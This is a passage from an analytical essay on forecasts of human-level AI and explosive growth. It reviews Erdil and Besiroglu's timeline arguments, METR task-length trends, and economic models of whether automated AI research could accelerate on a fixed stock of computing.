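None of this gives a clear forecast of growth. A share price depends on future profits and on the interest rate that investors use to discount them. As Chow and colleagues point out, explosive growth would raise both, so it could even lower share prices. A high share price for one chipmaker may only mean that it has few competitors. Interest rates and share prices can also rise together for a while. Real interest rates were high in the late 1990s, as the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy*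 (2026) notes, while technology shares soared and productivity grew faster.

Cowen's own remarks weaken his argument from the stock market. Patel asked why Cowen didn't borrow to invest more if he expected growth to rise. Cowen said that Silicon Valley had become very good at keeping gains in private markets, and that it was unclear what one could do with public shares. If so, public share prices will understate what investors expect from AI.

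He has since challenged people who worry about AI catastrophe to name investments that would pay off if they are right. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that such people had mostly advised him to buy shares, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. Nvidia's gains are some evidence that investors were slow to see how much AI companies would spend on chips, but not that investors are wrong about growth, because Nvidia's customers can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips long before people in the rest of the economy learn to use them.

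## The case for human-level AI around 2045

Erdil expects AI that can replace workers to be about twenty years away, which would make calm markets easier to explain. He and Besiroglu reasoned from how many major abilities AI still lacks, how much extra computing each earlier ability needed, and how much more computing the world can afford.

Erdil doesn't think anyone can date human-level AI by extending a trend. AI automates so little of the economy that extending the automation trend would put full automation centuries away, which he also rejects.

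### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu told Patel that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, an image-recognition program. He called this about ten years of progress, but AlexNet dates from 2012, so the growth was roughly fivefold a year for thirteen years. By his count, AI gained three big abilities over that period. Programs mastered games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then language models became fluent, and later reasoning models learned to do maths and write code. That is about one new ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude.

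He then suggested what AI might still lack as a remote worker: coherence over very long tasks, agency (carrying out a plan without supervision), and a full understanding of images and sound as well as text. If each took three orders of magnitude more computing, all three would take a billionfold increase. But Besiroglu thought computing could grow by only three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output, up from less than 2 percent when he spoke. That would be enough to add about one more ability quickly, and the others would have to wait while computing grew more slowly.

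The guests gave Patel no formula, but the argument is simple enough to turn into dates. The table assumes that training compute grows by 3.5 orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2030, then either doubles every year or grows 40 percent a year, about the rate cheaper chips alone would allow. The second column ignores compute and assumes that AI gains an ability every three years.

| Abilities still missing in 2025 | One every three years | Compute doubles yearly after 2030 | Compute grows 40 percent a year after 2030 |
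|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2038 | 2047 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2048 | 2068 |
| 4 | 2037 | 2058 | 2088 |

Erdil's date of 2045 is close to the result for three missing abilities if compute keeps doubling, or for two if it grows 40 percent a year. Besiroglu told Patel to move Erdil's date earlier by five years or 20 percent, which would put his own at about 2040. Going from one missing ability to two delays the date by nine or eighteen years, depending on how fast compute grows, because the rapid scaling ends soon after the first one arrives. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the number of missing abilities, which nobody knows how to measure.

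The count of past abilities is just as uncertain. Besiroglu grouped reasoning, coding and maths together. If they are three separate abilities, AI gained five abilities over nine orders of magnitude of compute, or one per 1.8 orders of magnitude. At that rate, three missing abilities would arrive in 2036 if compute doubled every year, twelve years earlier than in the table.

Erdil's date is also the middle of a wide range. In a debate with Barnett on Epoch AI's podcast in early 2025, he estimated the chance of AI matching the human brain by 2030, when the largest training runs might use around 10³⁰ operations. He put it at 20 to 25 percent if computing power mainly drives progress, and at about 15 percent after allowing for doubts about that assumption. He considers the five years to 2030 the most likely five-year period for a breakthrough, because he thinks compute will never again grow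 so fast. If no breakthrough comes by then, he expects a long wait.

In the same debate, he put AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, down from the 40 years he gave in a conversation not long before, in November 2023. The 30-year estimate fits the title of Patel's episode better than 2045 does.

### Moravec's paradox

Erdil and Besiroglu use Moravec's paradox to explain why agency should be harder for AI than mathematics. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that tasks easy for people are hard for computers, and vice versa. Almost no one can multiply two 100-digit numbers, but this was one of the first things machines could do. Picking up a cup is easy for a child but still difficult for a robot.

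The evolutionary explanation for the pattern is that natural selection has worked on some skills for much longer than others. Animals have needed to move, see and pursue goals for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made brains very good at these things. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess is much younger. Evolution never optimised people for chess, so machines can surpass them at it more easily.

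Erdil argues that the skills that vary least between people will be the hardest for machines to match. Computers needed around five orders of magnitude of extra computing and better software to go from the level of a middling chess club player, rated about 1200, to that of a world champion, rated 2800. People's brains differ very little in size or energy use, so he infers that chess ability is mostly unoptimised. Sprinting speed and the ability to assemble furniture vary far less between people than chess ability does.

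The paradox also explains why high test scores can mislead. People who win programming contests are usually good engineers, but the two skills needn't go together in AI. Besiroglu pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model at contest problems in early 2025, wasn't the best one for everyday programming.

Patel objected that long-term planning also seems to have evolved recently. Animals can't do remote work or plan for an environment they have never seen, he argued, so AI might learn planning as quickly as it learned maths. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals and have most of what a worker needs. He thought humans surpassed other animals mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another, and that an AI with an animal's abilities might already be close to AGI.

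Moravec's paradox is a useful guide to the order in which AI gains abilities, but it has exceptions. AI learned to recognise objects, an ancient skill, in the early 2010s, well before it could solve olympiad problems. The paradox also doesn't predict when AI will gain a skill. Engineers could take five years or fifty to reproduce one that evolution has refined for 500 million years. And remote work requires none of the bodily skills for which the paradox is strongest.

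### Jobs are more than their visible tasks

Erdil also thinks people with short timelines imagine that jobs are simpler than they are, and so need fewer abilities to automate. Patel asked how much Erdil would change his mind if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected that by the end of 2025 and thought it would mean little, since nobody has a job that consists of booking flights. Even travel agents spend only a small part of their time on it.

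Patel answered that everything else people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight. Erdil said this was like saying that everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies. The individual steps may be simple, but combining them is hard.

Combining tasks is hard partly because errors multiply, as in the O-ring model. An AI that gets each of ten daily tasks right 90 percent of the time will make no mistakes on only about one day in three. An employer who needs someone to check the work every day hasn't replaced the worker, though the worker may now get much more done.

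Early evidence supported Erdil. In October 2025, six months after the interview, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI agents on 240 real projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as designs, videos and data analysis. Human judges found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5 percent of them. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is only a starting point, but the models it tested were already excellent at maths and coding benchmarks.

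### Unhobbling and the length of tasks

Patel gave two arguments for an earlier date. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks today's models are already young general intelligences that people have hobbled. They get a few minutes of context, little training on office software, and no chance to learn the job. On this view, removing these limits is much easier than creating a new kind of intelligence. Patel's best example was ChatGPT, because turning a raw language model into a competent conversational partner took about 1 percent more computing. Teaching models to reason also took little computing.

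Besiroglu replied that building a reasoning model looks easy only in hindsight. Building one in 2015 would have required tens of thousands of processors, trillions of words of training text and several years of inventions that made models cheaper to run. Agency may also look simple in three or five years, after researchers have done a great deal of work to achieve it. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess without human examples, had also looked like the start of something general, but researchers who applied the method to maths got little from it.

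Progress since the interview favours Patel. By Erdil's estimate, the next ability should have needed about a thousand times more compute. At the usual fivefold growth a year, compute would have grown only about fifteenfold in the twenty months to December 2026. Yet agents have gone from getting stuck on web pages to doing long stretches of software work. Either agency needed much less compute than the estimate implies, or agents don't yet have what Erdil meant by agency.

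Patel's other argument used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve puts its success rate at 50 percent. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

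In March 2025, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about 900 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the end of 2030. Doubling every four months would take it to more than 70 working years by then, so the forecast is very sensitive to small differences in the doubling time.

Erdil objected to the tasks rather than the trend. METR can only use tasks that are compact and easy to score, such as minimizing a model's error on a dataset. Researchers rarely get problems like that and usually work with huge existing codebases and vague instructions. A person who did well on METR's tasks would probably be a good researcher, but an AI that did well might lack many other skills that every person has.

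METR largely agrees with him. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. The horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the project, who are slower than experienced employees. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. And agents performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

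### Barnett's shorter timeline

Barnett, who later founded Mechanize with the two guests, started from nearly the same count as Besiroglu but reached a much earlier date. In the debate he noted that AI had become capable of game playing, language and reasoning, one after another, over about ten years. He reasoned that if only three or four domains are left, human-level AI might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that those three advances had come with nine orders of magnitude more computing, and that no similar increase was available again. Barnett called this a very good point.

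He then gave a different reason for optimism, which was that one missing ability might account for most of the gap. Models in early 2025 lost track of a conversation after a few hours, while most jobs depend on context that builds up over months. Barnett thought that if AI could keep a coherent picture of a project, that alone might be a very large change. Erdil agreed that it could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but did not accept that it would bring explosive growth.

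Erdil argued that models also fail on short tasks, citing two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who posts examples of language models' limitations. In one, an AI has to find a password in a numbered row of files, each of which costs a dollar to open. Only one file contains anything, and if any file is empty, so are all the files before it. The password must be in the last file, because otherwise that file would be empty and so would all the others. Reasoning models opened files at random. In the other, the password is in a random file out of ten and is worth only three dollars. Finding it takes about five attempts on average, so the best move is not to play, but the models usually played and lost money.

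Barnett and Erdil disagreed mainly about transfer learning, or how far training on one kind of data helps with another. Barnett had been surprised by how much language models learned from ordinary text, and expected companies to fix the remaining weaknesses. Erdil thought the transfer was narrow. In his view, reasoning models solved hard problems largely by combining facts from an enormous memory, and didn't become sensible in unfamiliar situations. He also thought it more than 80 percent likely that a trillion tokens (word fragments) recording AI carrying out plans could easily be enough to make the existing models competent agents. Nobody had such data, and he couldn't say how expensive it would be to create.

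That concession seems important in hindsight. AI companies have since trained models heavily on simulated work, which is Mechanize's business. If data was the obstacle, how quickly companies can remove it depends more on money and effort than on increasing computing power by orders of magnitude.

Barnett was more cautious about the economy than about AI. He expected growth above 5 percent a year within 10 to 15 years, but thought even AI as good as humans at everything had only a 70 to 80 percent chance of bringing growth above 30 percent. Erdil expected growth above 5 percent in about 35 years. He guessed that AI would make output about 5 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, adding up to a percentage point a year to growth. That is about twice the boost Cowen expects, although Erdil thinks human-level AI is much further away than Cowen does.

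### Task length and remote work in 2026

METR's measure has risen faster than Patel's trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best model's horizon would be around 24 hours at the end of the year, up from five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would have given about three hours by then.

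The estimate is very uncertain, because METR has few tasks that long. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

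*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem in the same data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early progress was thus easier than the chart suggests, which makes the more recent gains more impressive.

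Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress stayed exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models were weaker on tasks that take judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The designs have still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to borderline above it for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

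AI companies' records of their own staff's work come closer to Erdil's idea of a real job. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. They did well at monitoring training runs, but failed three quarters of the difficult coding tasks involved in running models efficiently.

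The writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue against forecasts that rely on METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI does with 80 percent success in the two settings. Naam estimates that METR's chart would imply 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure of about 9 minutes at Google.

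The 26.7-hour figure is his own extrapolation from other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are doubtful. He also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead and that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. But a gap that large would probably remain after any reasonable correction. A 40-hour week contains 200 12-minute tasks, and an agent that succeeds at 80 percent of them fails at 40.

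The OpenAI figures suggest that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 80 percent at 12 minutes to about 46 percent at two to four hours. If both figures measure the same kind of success, length isn't the main difficulty. The agents also fail at many short tasks, such as Fraser's puzzles, which supports Erdil's view that they lack more than long-horizon coherence.

People outside the AI companies are giving AI longer tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the jobs would take a person, and the figure doesn't show how often the work was good enough to use. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI runs a real café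 and a shop, and lists the gap between clean tests and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

### The signs they named

Patel asked what would persuade the guests that they were wrong. Besiroglu named an AI that downloads an unfamiliar new game and plays it to the end, and OpenAI revenue of around $500 billion. Other claims in the interview can also be used to test their view, although the guests didn't promise to change their minds over them.

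| Sign | What the guests said in April 2025 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can book a flight | Erdil expected it by the end of 2025 and thought it would mean little | Met, around the turn of 2026 |
| AI finishes an unfamiliar new video game | Besiroglu would change his mind substantially | Unsettled; AI has finished old, well-documented games |
| OpenAI revenue of $100 billion | Besiroglu gave it about 40 percent and would not change much | About $13 billion in 2025 |
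| OpenAI revenue of $500 billion | Besiroglu would change his mind quite a lot | Not met |
| A new mathematical idea that interests mathematicians | Erdil had never seen one from a reasoning model | Met in 2026 |

Erdil's predicted date for AI booking flights was about right. Looking back on 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and AI, noted that models trained to reason had become much better at maths and coding but couldn't suddenly book a flight. It added that many people thought this was changing around the start of 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 and the agents built on it.

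The game is a better test because it requires planning, vision and learning in a situation new to the model. Claude could explain how to leave Mount Moon, a cave in *Pokémon Red*, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game. Google's Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* two weeks after the interview came out, with help from software an engineer had built around it. That doesn't settle Besiroglu's test, which specified a game released after the model's training and with no guides. *Pokémon Blue* is from 1996, and the internet is full of guides to it.

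In 2023 Erdil expected the leading labs to need about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year in revenue. By the debate, he found OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible, and he considered revenue a better indicator than maths scores. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled every year, and at that rate it would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to more than $100 billion in 2027 and $500 billion in 2029. He expects growth to slow, as it does for nearly every company, but so far he has predicted the slowdown too early.

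Of the signs Erdil cited, the one about mathematics has changed most. He told Patel that reasoning models knew more than any person but had never produced a concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician, not even a minor one that might appear in a Sunday magazine. Patel pointed out that the models were only six months old.

Thirteen months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements have many more such pairs than he conjectured, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

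The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, is a closer match to what Erdil wanted. He had said that proving a hard theorem isn't the same as having an original idea, but here the AI did both. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately, and implies that for many of them, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

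This result removes one of Erdil's main examples of what AI couldn't do, but it moves his date for automating remote work less than one might expect, because Moravec's paradox predicts early success in mathematics and, as he said in the debate, mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy. The result counts more against his doubts about automating AI research, which depends on original ideas.

He should give agency more weight. He told Barnett that AI would probably master another domain as important as maths before 2030, but guessed that it wouldn't be agency. At least in software, agency has come first. If it counts as one of three missing abilities, two are left, and the same arithmetic gives 2038 to 2047 instead of 2048 to 2068. If AI's weak results on messy work mean that agency doesn't count, the original range still applies.

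Neither guest seems to have published a new date since 2025. In summer 2025 the founders of Mechanize gave a range of 10 to 30 years for automating all work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts by 15 people and groups up to April 2026, of whom Besiroglu and Erdil predict the two latest dates. Everyone in it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

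In the debate, Barnett had asked Erdil about this pattern. If every revision goes in the same direction, he said, perhaps Erdil should move all the way at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to tell whether he was biased.

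## Whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware

Patel argued to Erdil and Besiroglu that AI might not need every skill of a remote worker to start improving itself. It would only have to automate AI research, which needs coding and reasoning, and models were already very good at both. Better AI could then supply the missing skills, and the full automation of remote work could arrive long before 2045.

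Patel described a loop that could run on the chips a company already has. Its AI researchers find ways to run AI with less computing, so the same chips can run more copies of them, and the extra copies find further savings. Experiments also need less computing, so the company can run more of them. He added that much of this work consists of writing faster low-level code, building training environments and choosing better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). Many AI workers could do this in parallel, and it doesn't take a brilliant new idea. Besiroglu estimated that running a model as good as the original GPT-4 had already become perhaps a hundred times cheaper.

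Besiroglu said the logic "seems fine". But he and Erdil doubted that an explosion would follow, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and because experiments need chips no matter how many AI researchers there are.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Extra researchers speed up progress only if their numbers grow faster than the work gets harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half, two AIs finish the first in a month and a half, and four AIs finish the second in just over a month. If each doubling keeps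 taking one and a half times as many papers as the last, the AIs would get through infinitely many doublings in eight months. But if each takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows.

The idea production function from Jones's growth model describes the same race. With A as the efficiency of AI software and R as the number of AI researchers, it is

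growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and leaving out a constant, gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. Economists usually express this as the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AIs to do it, so it takes the same time.

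Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. With β at 0.7, r is 1.43, and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. An infinite series of these doublings would take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 months. Efficiency can't double forever, so in practice it would reach the physical limit for those chips within about five months. With β at 1.4, r is 0.71, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. A thousandfold gain takes less than five months with β at 0.7 and almost four years with β at 1.4.

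Even the second case starts fast, with software becoming about fifty times as efficient in the first year. For comparison, Forethought estimates that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, or about quadrupled each year.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how quickly it does so. If researchers duplicate a lot of work and λ is 0.5, an r of 1.43 makes each doubling take 0.9 times as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings takes about ten months instead of five.

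The one-month estimate for the first doubling is also a guess. Forethought suggests a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

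### Estimates of the returns to software research

Erdil and Besiroglu had tried to measure r before their interview with Patel. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared gains in software with the growth of research effort in five fields, but it didn't cover language models. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate beside the older ones.

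| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Ninefold in 20 years |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 |
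| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Roughly tripled every year |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Besiroglu told Patel that the evidence was "a bit ambiguous" about whether progress would accelerate.

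Only chess has detailed data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure how much stronger each version is, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into savings in computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. These tests need computers, so the best estimate in the table is for an input that a software-only explosion couldn't easily multiply. It is less useful for judging what extra thinking would achieve.

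Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of linear programming, vision, reinforcement learning and SAT solvers, and they compared it with the number of people publishing papers. The SAT estimate is the highest and has the weakest evidence. Its rate of progress comes from combining a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the rule that hardware doubles every two years.

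The figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. Patel's loop depends on how much computing it takes to run a model, because that determines how many copies can run. The vision figure is for training a model, and the reinforcement learning figure is for the amount of practice a system needs. The difference may not matter much in vision, where OpenAI found that the computing needed halved every 15 months for running a system and every 16 months for training one.

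Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a software explosion. *GATE* (2025), the growth model that Erdil and Besiroglu helped build, nevertheless uses a default r of 1.25 for software. But the input in GATE is research spending, so an r above 1 doesn't by itself imply that AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

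Forethought uses mostly the same estimates but leans toward the opposite conclusion. It starts from the estimate for computer vision and raises it to account for two kinds of progress the estimate leaves out. Improvements after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, could double r, and new abilities could double it again, so Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software gains came while computing was growing, and an explosion on fixed hardware wouldn't have that help. The midpoint of that range, if halving and doubling count equally, is 1. Forethought's optimism about a software explosion therefore depends on quite uncertain adjustments in both directions.

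### Better researchers and cheaper ones

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, objects that the standard equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one good researcher. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model separates efficiency, or how much research AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, as slow sectors do in cost disease. Without efficiency gains, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks as capability improves.

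He measures the returns to research for both efficiency and capability, with a threshold of 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading labs about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The returns to capability are 3.45, which suggests that efficiency is more likely to be the limit.

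Both returns are above 1, but Tadepalli's uncertainty about each is wide enough to include values below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The share rose from zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

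Tadepalli's efficiency estimate has a further weakness, because he divides one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues used this method on chess, where efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, and got 2.4 instead of 0.83. If Tadepalli's estimate is too high by as much, the true value is well below 1.

Near the threshold, though, the exact value of r matters less than it seems. If r is 1.07 and λ is 1, each doubling takes 96 percent as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 8 times as long as the first. The chess estimates imply that each doubling takes 6 percent longer than the last, so ten take about 13 times as long as the first. In either case, software would become a thousand times as efficient, which would take roughly a year if the first doubling took a month. Whether progress later explodes or dies out would matter less to people living through that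 year than how fast it was at the start.

### Experiments and the chips they need

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that labs use for experiments, which is the subject of Besiroglu's other objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models it released. More AI researchers would have more ideas, but they would all need to test them on the same chips.

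Besiroglu told Patel that software has improved about as fast as hardware. Traditional software became roughly 30 percent more efficient each year, close to the pace of chips. Progress in AI software sped up in the deep learning era, as did growth in the computing used for AI. Patel answered that this doesn't show one caused the other. Rising investment could have driven both, since the money that bought chips also paid for researchers. Software also doesn't always keep pace with hardware. In a survey that Forethought cites, close to half of the types of algorithm had barely improved on large problems, even though computers kept getting faster.

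Besiroglu also said that labs with many chips make most of the important discoveries, many of which are about using chips well. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text in parallel. FlashAttention speeds up the transformer's central calculation, and the Chinchilla scaling law shows how to divide computing between a larger model and more training text. The Chinchilla law supports his claim, since DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models to find it, but FlashAttention came mainly from a small group at Stanford.

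Patel countered that OpenAI began with far less computing power than Google DeepMind and overtook it, and he thought Anthropic was now doing the same to OpenAI. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a lab with plenty of chips can still lose if it wastes them. An army with excellent generals and only a hundred soldiers won't get far, he said, but good generals still matter. His reply is fair, but it also weakens Besiroglu's evidence. Rich labs attract the best researchers as well as having more chips, so their success can't show which input mattered more.

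The most direct evidence in the interview was a survey by Kokotajlo. He asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing, and they said about a third of the usual amount. He chose a thirtieth because he expected AI researchers to work about thirty times as fast as people, which would leave each one with a thirtieth of the computing for every day of thinking. If they made a third of the usual progress in each of those days, they would still progress ten times as fast as people do. (Patel later described the answer as progress falling by one third, which makes computing sound less important than the researchers thought.)

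Erdil objected that a single researcher with few chips can still borrow ideas from colleagues who have many. Nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had one-thirtieth of the computing power. Besiroglu said some labs do give their training teams different amounts of computing power, but he knew of no published results and thought the differences would be too small to settle the question anyway. Ho and Whitfill want labs to test this by randomly assigning computing budgets to teams.

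The survey can still help show what an explosion requires. Suppose research output equals computing to the power γ times thinking to the power 1 − γ. If a thirtieth of the computing leaves a third of the output, γ is about 0.32. If computing is fixed and only thinking grows, an explosion requires r to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.5. The estimate of r is just below that for computer vision and above it for language models.

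Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two thirds, which raises the r needed for a software-only explosion to 3. They estimate that the leading labs' software improves about threefold a year, while their staff grows 2.3-fold and their computing 3.7-fold. When both inputs are counted, r is about 1, far short of 3. On these estimates, holding computing fixed cuts the effective returns to about a third of what they would otherwise be, so a software-only explosion would fail.

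Patel's point that experiments can come to need less compute could remove this penalty. If better software cuts the compute needed for experiments as fast as it cuts the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the threshold for r falls back to 1. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, such as training a model as good as GPT-4. If they learn mainly from experiments close in size to the newest model, better software doesn't help, because labs also use it to make the newest model more powerful, and testing ideas on that model takes as many chips as before.

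### How far thinking can replace experiments

The calculation with γ assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing and thinking. If the elasticity is lower, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on the speed of research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through an economist's version of this objection. With an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress about 30 times as fast as today. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, small changes in the elasticity greatly change this ceiling.

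| Elasticity between computing and thinking | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

Erdil told Patel that the question is how many orders of magnitude software could improve before the shortage of computing power limits progress, and that people don't have good intuitions about it. In a passage Davidson quotes, Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

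In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. They collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If the two replace each other easily, labs should have bought a lot more computing for each researcher.

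Labs did buy more computing per researcher, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, computing wouldn't hold back an explosion. But labs may have bought more because each experiment had to be larger. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of the newest model a lab could run, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

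The second estimate is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every lab always spent a third as much on it as on training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI, with nine times as much computing going to experiments as to final training runs. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's results gives much support to confident claims about computing, because a reasonable change in how they counted experiments reversed the answer.

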